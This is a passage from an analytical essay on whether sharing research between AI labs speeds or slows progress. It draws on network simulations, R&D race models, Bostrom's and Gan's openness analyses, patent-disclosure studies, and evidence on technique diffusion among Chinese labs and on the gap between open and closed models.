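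This advantage depends on the problem being hard. Zollman's simulations compared methods that worked 50% and 50.1% of the time. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) repeated the simulations with other values and found that limiting communication helped only when there were few researchers, each collected little data at a time, and the methods were nearly equal. Otherwise it only slowed everyone down. In the example with four researchers, if each test pointed the right way 80% of the time instead of 60%, the better treatment would survive about 94% of the time with or without sharing, and sharing would be quicker.

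### Groups that share only some of the time

In Zollman's model, researchers choose between two fixed methods. In technology, people often make progress by combining methods, which gives them another reason to keep working on several. Derex and Boyd tested this in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016). In groups of six, 144 students played a game in which they mixed ingredients to make a remedy for a virus.

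Each player started with six ingredients and had 72 tries at combining three of them. Some mixtures unlocked a new ingredient, which made better mixtures possible. Players could complete the first three steps along either of two separate lines of discovery, A and B, but the fourth step required the third ingredient from each line.

In twelve of the groups, all six players saw one another's results after every try. The other twelve groups were split into pairs. For the first 36 tries, players saw only their partner's results. After that, individual players occasionally visited another pair for three tries and then went back.

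| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the third step of line A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Reached the third step of line B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Reached both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups were ahead early on. Players usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two tries of its discovery, so the whole group soon followed whichever line had succeeded first. On average, these groups stopped improving after 35 tries. The pairs were slower, but they often followed different lines, and the visits let them combine what they had found. Every group that completed both lines reached the fourth step.

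David Lazer and Allan Friedman had predicted this pattern in a 2007 simulation study, *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*. On complex problems, well-connected groups did better than less connected ones in the short run but worse in the long run. Such problems have many solutions that no small change can improve, even though better ones exist. People who copy the most successful member of their group can all get stuck on the same inferior solution.

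But Derex and Boyd designed their game so that nobody could get past the third step without both lines, which made variety especially valuable. An earlier experiment they discuss, by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, had the opposite result. Participants searched a map for the most rewarding spot and could jump to any point at any time. Better-connected groups did better, since a single jump could get them out of a bad position.

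Separation didn't guarantee variety either. Five of the twelve partly connected groups failed to complete both lines, and in three of them all the pairs happened to follow the same line. Two other groups started on different lines, but everyone switched to the more successful one after the first visits. In a later model, described in *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018), an intermediate amount of separation worked best.

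The effect of sharing also depends on what people share. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015), an experiment with networks of 16 people, found that tightly clustered groups gathered a wider range of facts but came up with a narrower range of theories. For AI labs, this suggests that publishing measurements and failed runs might reduce the variety of approaches less than publishing a finished recipe, though nobody has tested that.

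### How far this applies to AI labs

The scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020 are a good example of a shared result leading many AI developers to a second-best method. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper later corrected them. Openness spread both the mistake and the correction, and DeepMind still checked the accepted rule after seeing it published.

The most obvious difference between labs and contests is the resources each trial requires. In the TopCoder experiment, a submission took about two hours of work, while a full-size training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This expense makes a competitor's results more valuable, since a lab would have to spend heavily to get them itself. It also makes a proven method more attractive than an untested one, so labs that shared everything might settle on one method too early.

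However, labs do most of their searching on small models, where they can run many trials and repeat the doubtful ones, so bad luck is less likely to mislead them. Rosenstock and colleagues' results suggest that withholding this kind of evidence would mostly just slow the search. The risk of being misled is greater with full-size models, because a few labs make a small number of expensive runs and the methods they compare may differ only slightly. If one lab reported that a technique had failed in a large run, the others might all drop it too soon. A lab can reduce this risk by explaining what went wrong, as DeepSeek did for tree search.

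A large lab can also preserve variety by keeping a small team on an unpopular idea while most of its staff work on the favourite, whereas each researcher in Zollman's simulations follows one method at a time. Competition gives labs a reason to do this, because a lab that only refines what everyone else has is unlikely to get far ahead. Zollman notes that the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens similarly argued that credit for being first encourages some scientists to work on approaches that others neglect.

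Secrecy may also protect little variety now. The leading labs converged on the same general design without publishing their recipes, so publishing them could hardly make their general designs much more alike. The labs may differ more in their data, reinforcement learning tasks and engineering, though outsiders can't tell. They would have the most to gain from combining methods in these areas, but they could also lose some variety by copying the leader.

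The labs are already more like Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups than isolated ones. Researchers who change employers carry ideas between labs, much as players did when they visited another pair, and a visible new technique seems to spread within months. This may be why the leaders haven't pulled away as record holders did in the closed data-science contests. The experiments suggest that some contact is better than none and that constant contact can be too much, but nobody knows where the labs are between those extremes, so the experiments can't settle whether more sharing would help.

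The timing of disclosure would matter too. If labs published their methods when they released a model, each would still work on its own for months before seeing what the others had done. That would preserve more variety than sharing every experiment as it finished, and each lab could still build its next model on the best published work. But labs would lose some of the benefit that Boudreau and Lakhani saw, because the successful group in their study could use one another's code while they were still working.

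## Whether labs would invest as much if they had to share

A lab that had to share every discovery with its competitors would earn less from its research, so it might fund less of it. If research budgets fell far enough, sharing would slow AI progress even though the labs no longer repeated one another's work.

Suppose a technique costs $100 million to develop. If the lab keeps it secret, its model becomes better than the others, customers switch to it, and the lab earns an extra $300 million. If every competitor gets the technique on the same day, customers have no reason to switch, and competition lowers prices, so most of the benefit goes to customers. The lab might then earn only $50 million, so it wouldn't develop the technique, even if customers would have gained far more than $100 million. AI labs have a reason to cut research that would lose them money, since research costs are the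 main reason they aren't yet profitable, according to Epoch AI.

The earlier example of four labs gives a rough idea of how much budgets could fall before sharing did more harm than good. If a quarter of the experiments overlapped, labs that shared perfectly could run 19% fewer experiments and still learn as much. If half overlapped, they could run 38% fewer. Larger cuts would slow the search, unless seeing one another's results also helped the labs choose better experiments.

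### How a race adds to research spending

Competition can also make labs spend more on research than they would if they decided together. Suppose two labs compete for a market worth 100 to the winner. Each can spend 10 or 30 on research, and its chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. The table gives one lab's expected profit.

| | Competitor spends 10 | Competitor spends 30 |
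|---|---|---|
| Lab spends 10 | 40 | 15 |
| Lab spends 30 | 45 | 20 |

The lab makes more by spending 30 whatever the competitor does, so both labs spend 30 and make 20 each. They would make 40 each if they both spent 10. Economists including Glenn Loury, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz modelled races like this around 1980, with patents as the prize.

The extra spending is a waste from the labs' point of view, because one of them would have won the market anyway. But it pays for real research and may bring a discovery forward. If sharing ended the race, the labs could become more profitable while AI progressed more slowly. Labs have a reason to spend more when the winner can keep the reward, whether they now spend too little or too much on research. Whether their current spending is too low or too high is therefore a separate question from how sharing would affect the speed of progress.

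Even if labs spent less because they had to share, progress wouldn't necessarily slow. In Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest, the participants who could see one another's code worked fewer hours and got the best result.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how openness would affect the speed of AI progress over different periods. At the time, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were still presenting their latest AI research at conferences.

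Bostrom thought openness would speed up AI development a little in the short term. Any number of people can use an algorithm at once, so releasing existing techniques lets more developers apply them straight away. He expected the effect to be small because so much was already public. Labs now keep much more secret, so they have more to release than in 2017, although most of the immediate benefit would go to developers behind the frontier.

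Over a period long enough for new research, the effect of openness depends on whether every lab is pushed to share or one lab chooses to. A law or strong social norm that pushed every developer to share would reduce duplication but also reduce the profit from new ideas, and Bostrom couldn't tell which effect would be larger. If a single lab chose to be more open than was good for its profits, the other labs would still have most of their reasons to invest. He thought this would plausibly speed up progress, especially if the lab worked on theory or better production methods rather than a product that competed with commercial ones. Even then, free research could discourage commercial research. Bostrom cites a 2003 model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which, under some assumptions, philanthropic inventions drive out so much commercial innovation that growth slows.

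Bostrom also gives several reasons why companies would continue to pay for research under a rule that made them share it:

- They need skilled researchers of their own to understand and use what others publish.
- Competitors take time to copy an idea, so its inventor has a head start even after publishing it.
- An inventor who knows early that a technology will work can profit from that knowledge, for example by investing in companies that will benefit.
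- The inventor may own something that the idea makes more valuable. A mining company that finds a way to reach difficult ore can profit from its own deposits, even if other mining companies copy the method.
- Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so openness helps a company recruit them.

A technique that gets more out of every chip is worth most to the lab with the most chips, even if every lab has it. A lab that had to share its techniques would also keep some of its head start, because a competitor that read about a technique would still have to adapt it and train a model. These incentives seem strong enough to keep the large labs doing research, though perhaps not on today's scale.

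Bostrom expected that in the long term, as developers approached superintelligence, a bit more openness would have at most a modest effect on the speed of progress. He was more worried that it would make the race closer. If everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in compute and data, and the leader might have only a small lead. A leader that needed six months to build and test a safety mechanism could then fall behind a less careful competitor. Openness could therefore keep AI progress fast by making it harder for the leader to pause.

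### Gan's model of three racing labs

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, reaches almost the opposite conclusion in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In Gan's model, labs slow down if they publish everything immediately, because none of them can gain a lead by hurrying.

The model has N labs. Each starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and works towards one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that puts a larger share of its compute into capabilities research gets there sooner, which improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, Π. Every lab also has a business worth B whether it wins or not. But faster research increases the danger of an AI catastrophe, which would destroy the value of all the labs.

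If lab n arrives in month T_n, its chance of winning the prize is

p_n = e^(−κT_n) / Σ_m e^(−κT_m)

where the sum covers all the labs. The constant κ measures how much a head start matters. At κ = 0 the prize is a lottery, and at a very high κ the first lab to arrive almost always wins. The model also uses these quantities:

- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much a lab's payoff loses in value if it arrives a month later.
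- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to earn, Π/(Π + NB).
- H is the cumulative hazard, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).
- V is the "value of a month", the amount by which H falls if development takes a month longer.

Suppose the labs are level and one considers arriving a month earlier. It would gain r by getting its payoff sooner. Its chance of winning would also rise by about κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying this by the prize and dividing by the lab's expected payoff, Π/N + B, gives a further gain of κ(N − 1)π/N. Against this, the lab's extra speed would add V/N to the hazard, since each lab accounts for one Nth of the total. The lab speeds up until the gains and the loss are equal:

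V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

This is the lab's hurdle for delay. It will accept another month only if the delay reduces the hazard by at least this much.

Now suppose every lab publishes its findings at once. Extra research by one lab brings the arrival date forward for all of them, so its chance of winning stays at 1/N and the term with κ disappears. If that research brings the shared date forward by 1/N of a month, the lab gains r/N and adds V/N to the hazard. These are equal when

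V = r

The hurdle also falls from Nr to r because the lab's research now affects the shared arrival date and the shared hazard in the same proportion. When each lab develops its own AI, it gets the full benefit of arriving sooner but counts only part of the danger it adds.

With Gan's values (three labs, r of 0.25% a month, κ of 0.075 and π of 0.5), the racing hurdle is 8.3% a month. With complete sharing it is 0.25%, or 33 times lower. The model gives these results:

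| | Compute spent on capability research | Time to the final milestone | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Labs publish everything at once, or follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs use half their compute for capability research and chose κ to match. The 69 months follow from these and other assumptions. If a head start mattered half as much, even the racing labs would take 29 months.

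The slowdown also depends on labs taking the danger seriously. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs, so the added risk is their only reason to limit research. Labs that ignored the risk would do as much research as they could, with or without sharing. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the probability of catastrophe has been 5% to 10%. If the probability at full speed were 5%, the value of a month at the racing pace would be 0.31%, barely above the 0.25% hurdle under complete sharing. Labs that published everything would then have much less reason to slow down.

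Research is free in the model, so it can't be used to test the common worry that labs won't pay for discoveries they have to give away. The model also leaves out the main benefit of sharing, which is what labs learn by combining their findings. Instead, the shared frontier moves at the labs' average level of effort. Including the cost of research would make progress under sharing look slower, while including the benefit of combined findings would make it look faster.

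Another odd feature is that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. After 69 months they would have nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start, while using hardly any of it to improve their models. Customers seem unlikely to pay for so many chips if models were improving so slowly. With fewer chips, development would take even longer.

Gan points out that real releases would differ from complete sharing. Labs publish after a delay and keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read what they publish. With a three-month delay, for example, a lab could still get ahead through research it did in the last three months before the milestone. The labs might therefore race hardest at the end, when Gan assumes the danger is greatest.

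This largely explains the disagreement with Bostrom, who expected openness to narrow the gap between developers without removing the advantage of being first. His view seems to better describe labs that publish a recipe some months after finishing a model. Gan's result still shows how much of the hurry could come from the prospect of a lead, but it is weak evidence that ordinary publication would slow the labs down.

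### When patent applications became public sooner

Patents provide better evidence of how companies respond when they must disclose their work earlier. The American patent office used to keep an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. A 1999 law required it to publish most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed in late November 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change in a letter to the Senate, arguing that it would stifle inventions, as CEPR's *Patent publication and innovation* recounts.

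*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) measured the effect using 316,563 American patents filed between 1998 and 2003, each with a "twin" at the European Patent Office covering the same invention. The European office published applications after 18 months throughout this period, so if American patents changed after the law and their European twins didn't, earlier publication was probably the reason.

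Relative to their twins, American patents received 14.7% more citations from other inventors' later patents in the ten years after disclosure. The increase was only 5.7% over five years, and citations fell over three years, so the benefit took time to build. The first citations also came 25% to 29% sooner after filing. Some of that speedup is automatic, because inventors can't cite an application until they can see it.

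Duplication seems to have fallen slightly. Hegde and colleagues measured how similar each patent was to later ones, using the technical categories that patent offices assign. Similarity fell by 2.1% among the closest matches, at the 95th percentile, but rose by 12% at the median. Inventors may have avoided repeating what they could now read about and used more ideas from other fields. They also abandoned fewer applications. However, a measure based on the patents' wording didn't show the drop among the closest matches.

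Companies also appear to have invested more. Patents had taken longer to grant in some fields than in others, so the new rule brought disclosure forward by more in those fields. Listed companies whose disclosure moved forward by about 16 months more than others' increased their research spending by about 4% more. Hegde and colleagues estimate that this was like raising the American tax credit for research from 20% to 26%. In the published version (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023), the rule brought disclosure forward by an average of about a year and a half instead of two years, but the 4% figure is the same.

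This counts against the idea that companies invest less whenever competitors can see their work. But the inventors still owned their inventions and could later claim royalties from anyone who had used them between publication and the grant of the patent. Hegde and colleagues expect that, without this protection, some inventors would have preferred to delay disclosure. Inventors could also avoid early publication by giving up foreign patents, and about 8% did.

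Patent protection can make early publication profitable. Hegde and Luo (2018), in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, found that biomedical inventors licensed their inventions about 10 months sooner after the US began requiring most patent applications to be published 18 months after filing. An AI lab that published an unpatented technique could not charge others to license it, because they could already use it for free.

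### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

The American government ran something like the reverse experiment during the Second World War. From July 1940, the patent office could order inventors to keep an application secret if publishing it might harm national defence. It issued about 11,200 of these orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications, and lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Daniel Gross, 2022) identifies most of the affected applications from surviving government records.

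Companies with a larger share of their patent applications sealed were less likely to patent in the same fields after the war, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and those without government research contracts reacted most strongly. Companies may have done less research in these fields or just stopped applying for patents. Gross leans towards the first explanation, because large companies would probably have reacted more if companies had only changed how they protected their inventions.

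Gross studied later inventors by taking advantage of the orders ending all at once, which meant that an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from 1945 became public within months. He compared secret patents with others from the same field and year. Among companies without war research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The gap was largest in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed follow-on work but didn't permanently suppress the ideas.

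There was no such effect among companies with war contracts, or in the full sample. Contractors could ask permission to disclose an invention to other trusted companies, especially military suppliers, and this may have limited the damage. AI labs are similar in that some information passes between them through hiring and gossip, even when they publish nothing.

The orders also withheld patent rights and made it harder to sell an invention. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for technical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about 10% of the terms from ordinary patents. Companies may have left the affected fields because they couldn't make money there, rather than because they couldn't see their competitors' findings. AI labs, by contrast, can keep a technique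 secret and still sell the model that uses it.

| | Publication | Inventor's exclusive rights | Later inventors' work | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 18-month rule | About two years earlier | Kept | More citations over ten years | Higher among the companies most affected |
| Wartime secrecy orders | Up to five years later | Withheld until the order ended | Fewer citations, for companies without war contracts | Companies moved to other fields |
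| AI labs under a rule to share | Earlier | Mostly lost | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |

The results on later inventors are more relevant to AI than the results on investment, because people can learn from a published method whether or not anyone owns it. Neither study covers companies that had to publish and also lost their exclusive rights, which is roughly what AI labs would face if they had to publish their recipes.

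### Why companies open or close their models

Some AI companies already give away expensive work. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes being open or closed as a strategic choice that depends on a company's business model, regulation and long-term position. A company that earns its money from something other than the model has less to lose by sharing it. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) contrasts OpenAI, whose business goal is to have the leading model, with Meta, which may also use AI as a tool for its other businesses. Google has also benefited from openness, because its free AI software led customers to rent its specialised servers.

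Lambert's *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) recommends a July 2024 essay by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as one of the clearest explanations of why Meta released open models. One of his arguments was that outside developers would help improve the models. This gives even a company that cares only about its own models a reason to share them, but the reason is weaker if competitors learn as much from the improvements as the company does.

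Meta has since become less open. It reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest of its open-weight Llama 4 models, in favour of a closed one. In April 2026, Epoch AI described reports that Meta's next model would be closed, and a later plan to release open versions "eventually". By late 2026, Meta had a closed model, Muse Wonder, and a weaker one, Muse Spark Open, that was free to download.

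Alibaba has released the weights of many of its Qwen models, but in April Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba too was moving further towards closed releases. Alibaba rents out computing power, so it can make money when customers run a free model on its servers. But other cloud companies can offer the same model without having to recover the cost of training it. This gives Alibaba a reason to keep its best models to itself, though it may have had other reasons for the shift.

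Competition can also lead a company to share more. The Chinese company Baidu had been committed to closed models but released the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's success as one of its reasons. When a good free model is already available, a company that is behind may gain more from giving its own model away to attract users and developers than from charging for it.

Meta, OpenAI and Google seem to release weights when keeping them exclusive is worth little, so their open models are poor evidence of how much they would invest if they had to share their best work. The usual commercial reasons for openness also apply more to weights than to recipes. A cloud customer needs the weights to run a model, but doesn't need to know how the company filtered its data or which experiments failed. A rule that made labs publish their recipes would force even most companies that release weights to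 reveal things they now keep secret.

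## What the Chinese labs' sharing shows

People who favour openness often point to China, whose leading labs are the closest thing to a real-world test of sharing. But the comparison isn't controlled. Besides publishing more, these labs have fewer chips, lower salaries and fewer customers than the American leaders. They mostly follow rather than lead, and they can train on the outputs of American models. American labs can also read the Chinese reports, so a technique that helps Moonshot may also help Anthropic. If sharing helped both groups equally, the gap between them wouldn't change.

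### How the labs share

Nathan Lambert visited most of China's leading labs in April 2026 and wrote in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that they felt much more like an ecosystem than battling tribes. Researchers spoke respectfully about their competitors, especially DeepSeek, which they considered the best at choosing and carrying out research. Several labs are a short walk or taxi ride apart in Beijing, and their researchers change employers about as freely as Californians do.

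Much of the sharing happens through the technical reports that Lambert credits with saving the labs compute. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2, for example, gives the network's layout, the changes to the optimiser and the number of training tokens (15.5 trillion). It doesn't include the training data or its exact mix.

Students also know a lot about how the labs train their models. Interconnected (2026), a newsletter by another member of the group, describes interns who stay for one or two years and have the same access to data, computing power and internal systems as permanent staff. Most are doctoral students who work at a lab because their universities can't afford the chips for their experiments. The lab lets them publish jointly with the university. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships, according to Lambert, and people worry that Google keeps its interns away from the important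 work.

The Chinese labs still withhold a lot, including their improved versions of open-source training code. In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Lambert told Grace Shao that China would save a lot of compute if DeepSeek released its training code and everyone adopted its architecture, but he thought the labs were too competitive for that. Each lab pays to pretrain its own base model. One lab's pretraining run took so long that Lambert wasn't sure the company would have survived if it had failed.

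Data is mostly private as well. Researchers told Lambert that the Chinese data industry was poor, so they often built their own reinforcement learning tasks. ByteDance, which the other labs fear most, doesn't release its best models. It is much richer than Moonshot or Zhipu and can read their reports, so its strength is poor evidence that secrecy works better.

The labs also disagree about how long to remain open. Some told Interconnected's writer that releasing a model with at least a trillion parameters was a waste because hardly anyone could run it. Others thought a lab needed a model that size to be taken seriously. *Open models recap*, by Lambert and Brand, reports that Alibaba announced in July that its next big Qwen model would have open weights.

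The visitors may have overestimated how friendly the labs are with one another. Lambert said that two to four communications or operations staff typically sat in on the meetings, and Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* warns that the people the visitors met were trying to make a good impression. Someone who said they worked at one of the labs commented under Lambert's article that tribalism there was real and that people may have hidden it from a visitor. The technical reports are better evidence because they show which techniques the labs took from one another.

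### How three techniques spread

The first is DeepSeek's latent attention. As a model writes, it stores information in the chip's memory about every earlier token. The space this takes up limits how much text the model can handle and how many people can use it at once. Latent attention compresses the information into a much shorter list of numbers. In its May 2024 report on DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek said the model needed 93% less memory for this than its earlier 67-billion-parameter model.

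Moonshot used latent attention in a small model, Moonlight, in February 2025 and in its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 that July. Zhipu still used an older method in GLM-4.5, also from July 2025, and switched to latent attention only with GLM-5 in February 2026, 21 months after DeepSeek's report.

Sparse attention spread faster. A standard model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes a great deal of computation in long documents. DeepSeek added a lightweight component that picks out the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, so the main calculation can skip the rest. DeepSeek published the method with an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, in September 2025, and Zhipu used it in GLM-5 less than five months later.

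Muon is an optimiser. Most optimisers adjust each weight separately, whereas Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the update, so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. In mathematical terms, if the proposed update is

M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V contain directions and Σ contains their strengths, Muon uses approximately UVᵀ instead.

The American researcher Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed the optimiser Muon in public in late 2024, using small models. In February 2025 Moonshot published the changes needed to use it in larger models, along with its code. Moonshot found that Muon matched AdamW, the standard optimiser, with only about 52% of the compute. Zhipu used Muon in GLM-4.5 five months later.

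The table also includes DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation, the reinforcement learning method behind R1. The times run from the first lab's publication of a technique to a rival's release of a model that used it.

| Technique | Published | Adopted by a rival | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Moonshot's Moonlight, February 2025 | 9 months |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Zhipu's GLM-5, February 2026 | 21 months |
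| Sparse attention | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Zhipu's GLM-5, February 2026 | Under 5 months |
| Muon for larger models | Moonshot, February 2025 | Zhipu's GLM-4.5, July 2025 | 5 months |
| Group relative policy optimisation | DeepSeek, February 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, September 2024 | 7 months |

These delays are surprisingly long. The earlier estimate for closed labs was that a visible technique requiring fresh pretraining takes five to nine months to spread, including the time before the first lab reveals anything. The Chinese labs usually took that long even though they started with a written explanation. Most of the delay probably comes from testing the technique and training a new model, which publication can't eliminate.

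Openness probably makes more difference to which techniques spread. Nobody could have worked out from Kimi's answers that Moonshot had changed its optimiser, but Zhipu could read about it and download the code. (Jordan later joined OpenAI, so at least one closed lab has had every opportunity to use Muon too.)

The labs still had to run their own experiments. When Zhipu combined latent attention with Muon, the model did worse than with Zhipu's older attention method. Zhipu fixed this by applying Muon separately to each attention head, one of the parallel units that decide which earlier tokens matter. Moonshot tested how many heads Kimi K2 needed and used half as many as DeepSeek-V3. Doubling the number improved the model only slightly and made long texts take much more computation to process.

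Zhipu's GLM-5 is a good example of how sharing can help progress, since it combined DeepSeek's attention methods with an optimiser that Moonshot had adapted. Those methods worked for Zhipu, but other labs told Lambert that they test DeepSeek's ideas and reject some because they don't improve their own models. Even with this sharing, research takes three fifths of the compute at some Chinese labs and about half at others, according to Interconnected.

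### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI has the best long series on how far open-weight models lag behind the best models overall. It combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date when the best model in the world wasn't significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months from January to May 2026.

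The size of the gap depends a lot on the definition of catching up. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark data many times and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When it required the open model's main score to be higher, the 2026 gap grew from four months to six. Dividing the average difference in that period, 8 points on the index, by the frontier's rise of 14 points a year would give a gap of about seven months.

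Chinese models specifically have been further behind. Epoch AI found that they had trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Part of the difference is that the best open-weight models used to be American. On the measure Raschka uses, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in 2024.

Among later releases, Raschka puts the gap at 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's gap had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Raschka dates each model by when the public could first use it, so these figures understate the lead of a lab with a strong unreleased model.

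Government testers have usually found larger gaps. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Zhipu's June model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. For cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a gap of six to seven months on Epoch's cybersecurity index.

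| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, spring 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, June 2026 | 6 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
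| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 | 6 months |

The evidence is mixed on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. On the index used in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the gap peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to 2 to 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?*, which includes private benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025.

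Mozilla compared the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete and found that open models were 4.4 months behind but improving faster. Their task length doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but these rates come from only a few models and could easily change. Overall, the evidence is consistent with a gap that has stayed within a few months of its early 2025 size, with no clear trend since then.

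### A tenth of the compute

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with roughly an eleventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for GPT-5, a difference well within the margin of error.

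A rough calculation gives the gap one would expect from compute alone. Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example. A lab with all the leaders' techniques but a tenth of their compute would then be behind by

12 × ln(10) / ln(15) ≈ 10 months

Most of the measured gaps are smaller, so something must be making up for the missing compute. The next table shows how much more efficient a lab would have to be than the leaders if it had a tenth of their compute.

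| Measured gap | Efficiency needed, relative to the leaders |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.1× |
| 4 months | 4.1× |
| 6 months | 2.6× |
| 8 months | 1.6× |

American labs can read the same reports, so openness can explain this only if it helps the Chinese labs more. It might, because shared interns and talk between labs mostly benefit people in China, and the leading American labs may already know much of what the reports contain. But there are several other explanations.

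The real gap between Chinese and US models may be larger than the public scores suggest if Chinese labs train their models to do well on benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind in CAISI's tests. The results below come from CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. They include PortBench, CAISI's own test of how well a model can rewrite software in another programming language, whose tasks aren't public.

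| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (public) | 91% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| School competition maths (public) | 99% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Fixing software faults (public) | 75% | 74% | 87% | 81% |
| PortBench (private) | 42% | 44% | 61% | 78% |

The Chinese models do much worse on the private test. This may be partly because the labs trained them for the public tests, but the science and maths scores are also too close to 100% to show much difference between models. The eight-month figure is therefore probably a better guide to general ability than the two-month one, and an eight-month lag is much easier to explain.

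Epoch AI attributes a several-fold gain in efficiency to distillation, and that gain alone would be enough to explain most of the table. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert told Shao that he still didn't know how often Chinese labs hacked American services to extract hidden reasoning and how often they just paid for ordinary answers.

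Kimi K3's comparatively poor cybersecurity results are weak evidence for the American government's accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. The Decoder thought the results supported the accusation, and a distilled model might well do poorly in areas where the original model refuses to answer. But a lab that simply hadn't trained its model for cybersecurity would get similar results.

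Following is easier than leading because a lab that is behind knows which goals are achievable and can skip many dead ends. A Moonshot engineer told Lambert that it helps not to be trying to push the frontier. Followers can also buy data more cheaply. A researcher in Beijing told Shao that American labs pay tens of millions of dollars for exclusive datasets, and that Chinese labs wait two or three months for the exclusivity to end, then buy the same data for a tenth or a twentieth of the price. Following in this way would produce a gap of several months even if no Chinese lab published anything.

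**Chinese labs may have more compute for research than you would expect from their spending.** Brand pointed out that they have far fewer users to serve, so they can use more of their chips for research. He and Lambert also thought the labs had gained many more chips over the previous six to nine months through smuggling and data centres in countries such as Malaysia. If their real compute disadvantage were fivefold instead of tenfold, the expected gap would fall from about ten months to seven.

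Chinese labs may have advantages in talent and organisation that don't depend on publishing. Lambert thinks that young researchers adapt quickly to new methods and are more willing to do dull work that improves the final model. He has heard of an American lab paying a researcher to stop complaining that their idea had been left out. Chinese salaries are also lower, so the same money buys more research.

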